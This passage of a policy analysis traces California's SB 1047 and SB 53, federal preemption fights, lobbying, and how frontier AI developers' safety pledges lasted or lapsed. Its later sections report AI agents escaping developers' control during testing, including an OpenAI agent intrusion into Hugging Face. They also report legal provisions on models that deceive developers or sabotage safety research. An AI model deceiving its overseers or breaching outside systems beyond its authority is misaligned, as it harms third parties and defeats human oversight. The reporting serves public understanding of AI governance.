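| Count the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Added; "reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance" |
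| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new agency | Publication added, with access for the attorney general |
| Cover adapted models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million threshold |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove customer checks at large computing clusters | Kept |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader protection kept, with lighter duties for contractors |
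| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |

The change in the standard of care mattered because nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. A developer meets the reasonable care standard, the usual test in negligence cases, by taking the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, even if an accident still happens.

Other companies besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited "Anthropic and others", and Calvin, whose organisation backed the bill, mentioned talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The $10 million threshold closely matches Anthropic's letter, but Calvin presented it as protection for open-source developers.

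Some amendments strengthened the bill. They turned guidance for auditors into binding rules, with penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Opposition to the new agency also led to amendments that would have required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version only required them to send to the state.

On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic still worried about court orders issued before any harm occurred and about how the state would direct auditors, but it thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It already had a framework and had applied it to two major launches, so the bill would have changed less at Anthropic than at a developer without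 one. There is no sign that the negotiations changed how Anthropic tested or secured its models.

The concessions did not end the opposition. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and TechRepublic noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against the bill. The Assembly still passed it 49 to 15, according to the California State Senate.

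### OpenAI's letter and the promises that can be checked

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they had the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It said the 2023 White House commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". It also listed three federal bills it supported, which would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, given researchers better access to computing and other AI resources, and expanded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills would have required a developer to test a model.

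Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state bodies enforcing rules on weapons risks. But it asked for no specific amendments, so there was nothing to negotiate. Wiener could embarrass OpenAI by pointing to its voluntary commitments, though he had no way to enforce them.

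The letters contain hardly any promises about safety practices. Neither company committed to running a particular test, hiring an auditor or reporting incidents to the state if the bill failed. Most of the statements that can be checked are about which laws the companies would support.

Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if legislators made all the amendments it requested. They made only some, and Brice reported that Anthropic never formally supported or opposed the final bill. SB 53 was a better test because its lighter approach was much closer to what the company had asked for. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, after considering the lessons of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). SB 53 gave developers the lighter duties Anthropic had asked for, but not the shared liability for catastrophes that the company had offered in return.

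OpenAI's position on state laws is hard to reconcile with what it did later. In 2024 it told Wiener that states should concentrate on targeted issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444 in Illinois, a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some very large disasters (Fortune, 2026). The shield would cover death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including cases involving biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had wanted states to leave these risks to the federal government. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI seems to have objected less to states legislating on catastrophic risks than to the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed.

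Citing a safeguard to California legislators did not commit a company to keeping it. Anthropic's July letter described its framework as an effective way to manage risk, but in February 2026 the company dropped the framework's promise to pause development.

### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption bills can also influence companies without passing, by making early compliance with state bills less worthwhile. In the earlier example, three states each had a 0.2 chance of passing a similar law, so the chance that at least one would pass was about 0.49. If there is a 0.3 chance that Congress overrides all three without imposing duties of its own, the chance that a company will face at least one state law falls to about 0.34. With the same costs as before, the company would need a private benefit of about 4.9, rather than 2.7, to justify complying early.

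The most ambitious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in May 2025. It was the top priority for technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Companies did not always ask for it openly. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic had mentioned preemption of state laws in its policy submission. American Edge, a lobbying group backed by tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending seven figures on advertisements for the moratorium.

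Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but then withdrew, saying the compromise did not adequately protect children and creators. Critics objected that even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment that Blackburn sponsored with Senator Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

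Cruz tried again that September, when California had just passed SB 53, as Biometric Update noted. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Congress left that language out of the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order also called for his advisers to draft a federal law to replace state rules, since an executive order cannot repeal them.

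The White House (2026) published its proposal for that law on 20 March. It would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else used their models to break the law. This would have ruled out state laws imposing the shared liability that Anthropic had offered in 2024. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. The proposal's main provision on frontier risks was for national security agencies to understand the models and make plans, in consultation with developers.

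The framework called for age checks, parental controls and features to reduce self-harm, and would have let states enforce their general child protection laws. A developer that expected Congress to adopt the framework would still have had reason to prepare protections for teenagers, but much less reason to prepare for state audits of catastrophic risks.

The House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the largest developers would have undergone audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Preemption of this kind need not slow preparation for audits, because a company that no longer faces a state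 audit still has to prepare for a federal one.

### Whether preemption slowed developers down

There is little public evidence that any frontier developer postponed a safety practice because it expected Congress to override the states. The proposed 2025 moratorium was under consideration for less than two months, which was too short for most companies to cancel a testing programme. It also could not affect the European rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply that August. The executive order came about three weeks before SB 53 took effect, when developers had to be nearly ready to comply. Hochul signed New York's law later in the same month as the order.

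Developers also continued to adapt to state laws after the White House published its framework. The voluntary governance framework that Crowell & Moring described was designed to match the laws of three states, including the one Illinois enacted in July 2026. A company that expected preemption to succeed soon would have had little reason to write one. The push for preemption may still have slowed work that outsiders could not see, such as preparing for audits that only an unpassed bill would have required.

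The effect on legislators was clearer. By March 2026, AI bills were stalling in Republican-led states as the White House pressed for a national standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida's House speaker said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead. By that summer, Blackburn had also changed her position and was trying to hold back some kinds of state bills, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If fewer states introduce or pass bills, developers face a weaker threat of regulation, even though Congress has not overridden any state laws.

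### Anthropic's alternative to a moratorium

Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In a June 2025 New York Times article, Amodei called it too blunt and argued for a national transparency standard. On 7 July, six days after the Senate vote, the company published a proposal for a transparency standard that it said could work at federal, state or international level.

The proposal would have applied only to the largest developers, with suggested thresholds such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and capital. Each developer would publish a framework for managing severe risks and a system card for its models. The proposal would also make it illegal to lie about compliance and would protect whistleblowers. It resembled the transparency half of Anthropic's July 2024 letter but left out the liability for catastrophes.

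It addressed the moratorium's main weakness, which was that it would have stopped states from regulating without setting any federal safety rules. It also gave legislators a text that at least one large developer had said it could accept. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 two months later, it still preferred federal rules but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

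Anthropic was already publishing a framework and system cards, so following its own proposal required little new work. A law based on that proposal would mostly have affected competitors that published less. Anthropic may have wanted the law for safety reasons, but it also stood to gain if rivals had to do work it was already doing.

Other companies continued to resist. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency, again offering existing commitments in place of new duties. Gizmodo reported that trade groups whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta opposed SB 53, and that legislators had reduced the detail companies would have to disclose, partly at the industry's request.

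### Developers and the Senate talks of 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was publicly and privately lobbying Congress to act, according to IAPP. Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill within a week.

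*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic was sceptical. Democrats and safety groups were also sceptical, and critics complained that the bill might let the industry police itself. On 16 September, ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups urged senators to let the government set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

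OpenAI's support was consistent with its 2024 letter, where it asked for federal rules instead of state ones. But the Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, so supporting it was not simply a request for more regulation. A developer that already faced duties in California, New York and Illinois could have preferred a single federal duty of care without wanting stricter rules.

Anthropic's position fits what it wrote to Newsom in August 2024, that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark was August 2026. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate agreement on hold. If the report is right, a developer helped delay a safety bill, possibly because it thought the bill was too weak. Cruz gave a more general explanation, telling Everett and Gold that the two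 parties had not yet agreed on the text.

The talks probably did little to change what either company did with its models that month, because there was no published text to follow.

### Money for and against regulation

Developers and their investors also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own committees for state races. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donors and groups reported these totals themselves, and the money committed may not all have been spent.

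In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but Hochul had not yet signed. A campaign against him could make other legislators fear being targeted if they sponsored similar bills, though it could not undo the vote. It may also have added to the pressure on Hochul while she was negotiating changes to the bill.

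That kind of campaign can discourage legislation even in states where the committee spends nothing. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce a bill, and companies in that state will have less to prepare for. Such a campaign can also backfire by giving a little-known candidate national attention as the person AI investors want to stop.

### What heavy lobbying says about a threat

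Heavy lobbying against a bill suggests that companies took the threat seriously, since they would not spend much to stop a bill that had no chance of passing or one they expected to pass regardless. Large spending is most likely when the outcome is uncertain and a company believes its money can change it.

Whether a developer adopts a safety practice early depends partly on how likely the bill looks to pass after the lobbying. Suppose a bill would cost a developer 100 if it passed, and lobbying would cut its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.1. The developer should be willing to spend up to 40 on lobbying. But at the lower chance, a practice that costs 10 to adopt now, or 15 if the bill passes, would need a private benefit of 8.5 to be worth adopting early, compared with 2.5 at the original chance. A bill can therefore be a serious threat and attract heavy lobbying, yet lead to almost no early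 compliance.

SB 1047 set off what Brice called an intense lobbying campaign, and it was a credible threat because it had passed both houses. Yet developers' published frameworks showed little sign of preparation for its audits or shutdown requirement. Developers may have expected Newsom to veto the bill, or they may have planned to start preparing only once he signed it. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium gives reason to doubt that companies could count on winning every such fight, even with the support of White House advisers.

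Since the November 2026 elections, developers have less reason than they had in September to assume that congressional leaders will keep a strict federal AI law from reaching a vote. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had affected their choice. Trump can still veto a bill, so a strict federal law is far from certain in 2027.

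## The case that unpassed bills leave little behind

Companies spend large sums to stop AI bills, so they evidently take some of them seriously. But a bill can worry a company for a year and change nothing after it fails. The argument that unpassed bills leave little behind has four premises:

- Companies facing a possible law adopt mainly the practices that cost little.
- The threat ends when the bill fails.
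- Costly practices lapse when nobody enforces them.
- The practices that last have other causes.

The premises partly conflict. If companies adopted only cheap practices, there would be few costly ones to lapse. And a lapse after a veto means the bill's influence has faded only if the bill was one reason companies adopted the practice.

SB 1047 is the best test of whether unpassed bills leave much behind. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the fifteen months between, no American law required frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report dangerous incidents.

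### Cheap documents and costly safeguards

Developers have been more willing to publish safety documents than to give anyone the power to block their decisions. Five American developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by June 2026, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

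The index's grades show a similar gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, the highest grade was a B+ for information sharing, a B- for safety frameworks, and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns whether a company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable systems. A small panel assigned the grades, and the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules. Still, the pattern fits the premise that companies start with the easiest measures.

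Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons are a counterexample. In May 2025, the company activated safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which include tighter security and classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Classifiers take skilled staff to build and computing power to run. But Anthropic (2026) says its own framework led it to develop them, and SB 1047 had failed more than seven months before the company activated them. The example shows that a developer will pay for safeguards, but not that it will do so because of a bill.

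A better objection is that a bill could matter a good deal even if it only led companies to write things down, because a later law could make those documents binding. OpenAI's framework took relatively little effort to write in 2023, but since January 2026 the company has risked fines if it breaks that framework, and a watchdog group has already accused it of doing so.

### Whether the threat ended with the bill

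By early 2026, at least one developer thought the threat of federal regulation was weak. Anthropic wrote in February that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

The threat of legislation in California hardly paused after the veto, as Wiener introduced SB 53 exactly 100 days later. Other states also considered frontier AI bills, and CSIS describes governments and companies as evolving together, with state bills inspiring a possible federal one. A developer that dropped its safety framework in October 2024 would still have faced the prospect of regulation by several legislatures and the European Union.

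Whether the threat of legislation ended depends on the requirement. Legislators kept proposing to require published frameworks. California dropped outside audits from its plans, but Illinois and New York were discussing them by June 2025. The shutdown requirement seems to have attracted little interest until the incidents of 2026. If companies had been responding closely to legislation, they would have kept their frameworks and stopped work on shutdown capability. Their published frameworks fit that prediction, but only because most companies had shown no sign of preparing for a shutdown requirement while SB 1047 was pending.

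### System cards and competitor clauses in 2025

Two well-known lapses in disclosure came about six months after the veto. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

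Both cases suggest that developers become less careful about disclosure when nobody can penalise them. But they are only weak evidence that SB 1047's influence was fading, because the bill would not have required a public system card for each model.

The lapses were also selective. OpenAI released its more capable o3 model with a system card in the same week as GPT-4.1. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched in November 2025. By then, the European rules applied and Newsom had signed SB 53. Those laws may have helped, but criticism of Google's earlier delay could also explain the timely release of the card.

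OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 was a more serious change. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

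Anthropic made a similar change even sooner. Its original framework let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the second version to 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto.

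Anthropic had probably been drafting the new version for months, when it could not have known what Newsom would do, so its release soon after the veto doesn't show that the veto prompted the change. Competition, which was growing whether or not California had a law, better explains both companies' clauses.

The veto did remove a limit on how far the companies could rely on these clauses. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models had no explicit exception for developers whose rivals were reckless. OpenAI and Anthropic could still have rewritten their frameworks, but a court could have decided whether a release broke the ban.

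### What the transparency index measures

Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index seem at first to follow SB 1047's rise and fall. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, and 58 in May 2024, while it was pending. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average had fallen to about 41 by December 2025.

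Changes in method explain much of this. For the 2023 edition, researchers collected what companies had already made public. In 2024, they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The companies scored that year disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which helps explain why the average score rose 21 points. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added more on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14 points.

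Scores for the same companies are a better guide, although the new indicators still affect them.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points that these six companies lost. Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost so few that the rewritten indicators might explain their whole decline. Some of the overall decline was real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

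Little of this is relevant to SB 1047, which would not have made developers publish their training data or energy use. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers influence this kind of disclosure more than bills do. Wan and colleagues concluded that scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency, and that there is little sign of industry-wide pressure.

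Some companies became more open in late 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five developers answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time. No law required them to answer, and doing so takes very little effort compared with other safety practices. The same edition found that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments.

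### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The best evidence that developers drop burdensome promises dates from after SB 53 took effect. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version removed this language.

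The new version also weakened some of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic had intended to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by governments. The new version made that standard a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to meet it alone. Anthropic had also promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It dropped both this promise and the threshold.

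Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and added new forms of disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, but the threshold is high, and none of Anthropic's models met it in February. The company also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the roadmap, the risk reports and the provision for external review.

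Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, which meant that Anthropic could not show the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either.
- The political climate was hostile to regulation.
- Some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard "currently not possible".

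In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because the company was open about what it would and wouldn't do. But Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless.

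The revision supports the premise that burdensome practices lapse without enforcement, though Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and a competitor clause gave the company a way out. The promise had therefore placed little burden on Anthropic until its models approached the thresholds, and the company withdrew it before having to act on it.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is much weaker evidence that SB 1047's influence faded, because the company made the promise in 2023, before the bill existed, and kept it for almost seventeen months after the veto. But the veto may still have mattered, since a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks would have applied to Anthropic's rivals too and given the company less reason to fear falling behind. Anthropic had an interest in blaming competitors and governments for its decision, but competition is a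 real problem for a company that promises to stop on its own.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments built a durable replacement.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", in a passage that IAPP quoted. Less than six months later, with the law in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and expanded its disclosures. SB 53 requires disclosure but not a pause, and according to Williams and Freund, the information in the new risk reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU require.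 Anthropic's record therefore fits its warning fairly well, since it dropped a promise that the law did not require it to make.

### What changed when SB 53 took effect

If unpassed bills leave little behind, an enacted law should produce things that no bill did. One example is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties and keeps separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation makes the voluntary policy easier to revise, although a misleading promise in either document could still cause legal trouble.

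SB 53 also created a channel, run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), for reporting incidents and internal risks, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office does not have to publish anonymised annual reports on incidents until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so it is hard to tell how well the channel works. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported.

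Whistleblower policies changed less than SB 53's reputation suggests. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns before SB 53, after news coverage of the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. The law added legal protection for employees who complain to regulators, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers it covers. The attorney general's first public figures on complaints are not due until 2027.

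The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that it could not, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

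The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so nobody outside knows whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading. The dispute would have mattered less before 2026, because OpenAI could then interpret its framework however it liked without breaking an AI law. But it also shows how vague wording protects a company. ARI had complained that SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

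An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, because nobody was hurt, the hack could count only under the law's rule on models that deceive their developers. They thought the required increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish. Even a mandatory report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

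OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but it may not have had much choice. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier without naming the source. Mission Local also reports that the outside investigators, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, had access to just 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had responded.

For incident reporting, the failed bill and the enacted law differed little when it mattered most. Wiener believes that SB 1047, which defined incidents more broadly, would have covered the hack, though he has an interest in defending his bill.

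### Promises that outsiders can use

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer protection law, and on rules against public nuisances. Bonta is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He could have brought most of this case even if the legislature had never passed an AI law.

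Part of the case depends on what OpenAI had promised. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's statements about safety and security deceptive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

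The lawsuit raises a serious objection to the premise that practices lapse when nobody enforces them. A company that publishes a promise while a bill is pending may have to defend it in court years after the bill fails. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, expected consumers to use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices, and thought employees' right to complain could change companies from within. Journalists and campaigners can also use the promises, as they did with Google's in 2025.

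But the same legal risk gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic said the goals in its new roadmap are not hard commitments. Lawsuits may therefore help keep existing promises in place but lead companies to make vaguer ones in the future.

### Practices that lasted, faded or came back

Frameworks have lasted longest, though in altered form, and some developers have assigned staff and set up procedures to carry them out. Anthropic, for instance, has an executive responsible for its framework, a channel for anonymous reports of violations and an annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. Dismantling these would save some money, but staff would object and outsiders would notice. It is easier to keep them and weaken the frameworks' rules, which is roughly what happened to the pause pledges.

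The table lists the most likely causes of these changes. "New" means that the practice began only when the law applied.

| Practice | Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Lasted, with revisions | Seoul commitments at first, then European and state laws |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Lasted | Its own framework and a manageable cost |
| Pre-release testing by the British institute | Lasted | Expertise that developers find useful |
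| Promises to pause unilaterally | Faded | Competition, and no law that bound rivals |
| Anthropic's plan to secure weights against governments | Faded | High cost and the need for government help |
| Disclosure about training data and computing | Faded at some companies | Little legal or commercial pressure; changed scoring explains part of the fall |
| System cards at release | Came back by late 2025 | Public criticism, European rules and the signing of SB 53 |
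| Holding back a model over safety concerns | Came back at OpenAI in September 2026 | The summer's agent incidents |
| Confidential summaries of internal risks | New in 2026 | SB 53 |

SB 1047 is not the most likely direct cause of anything in the table, which supports the premise that lasting practices had other causes. But some of those causes are connected to the bill. Part of SB 53 came from SB 1047, and SB 53 now helps keep frameworks and system cards in place, so the vetoed bill deserves some credit for that, though only indirectly.

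New bills can also renew the pressure that an old one created. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. The hack probably changed OpenAI's position more than any bill did. But after it, legislators were very likely to propose new rules, and OpenAI had good reason to help write them.
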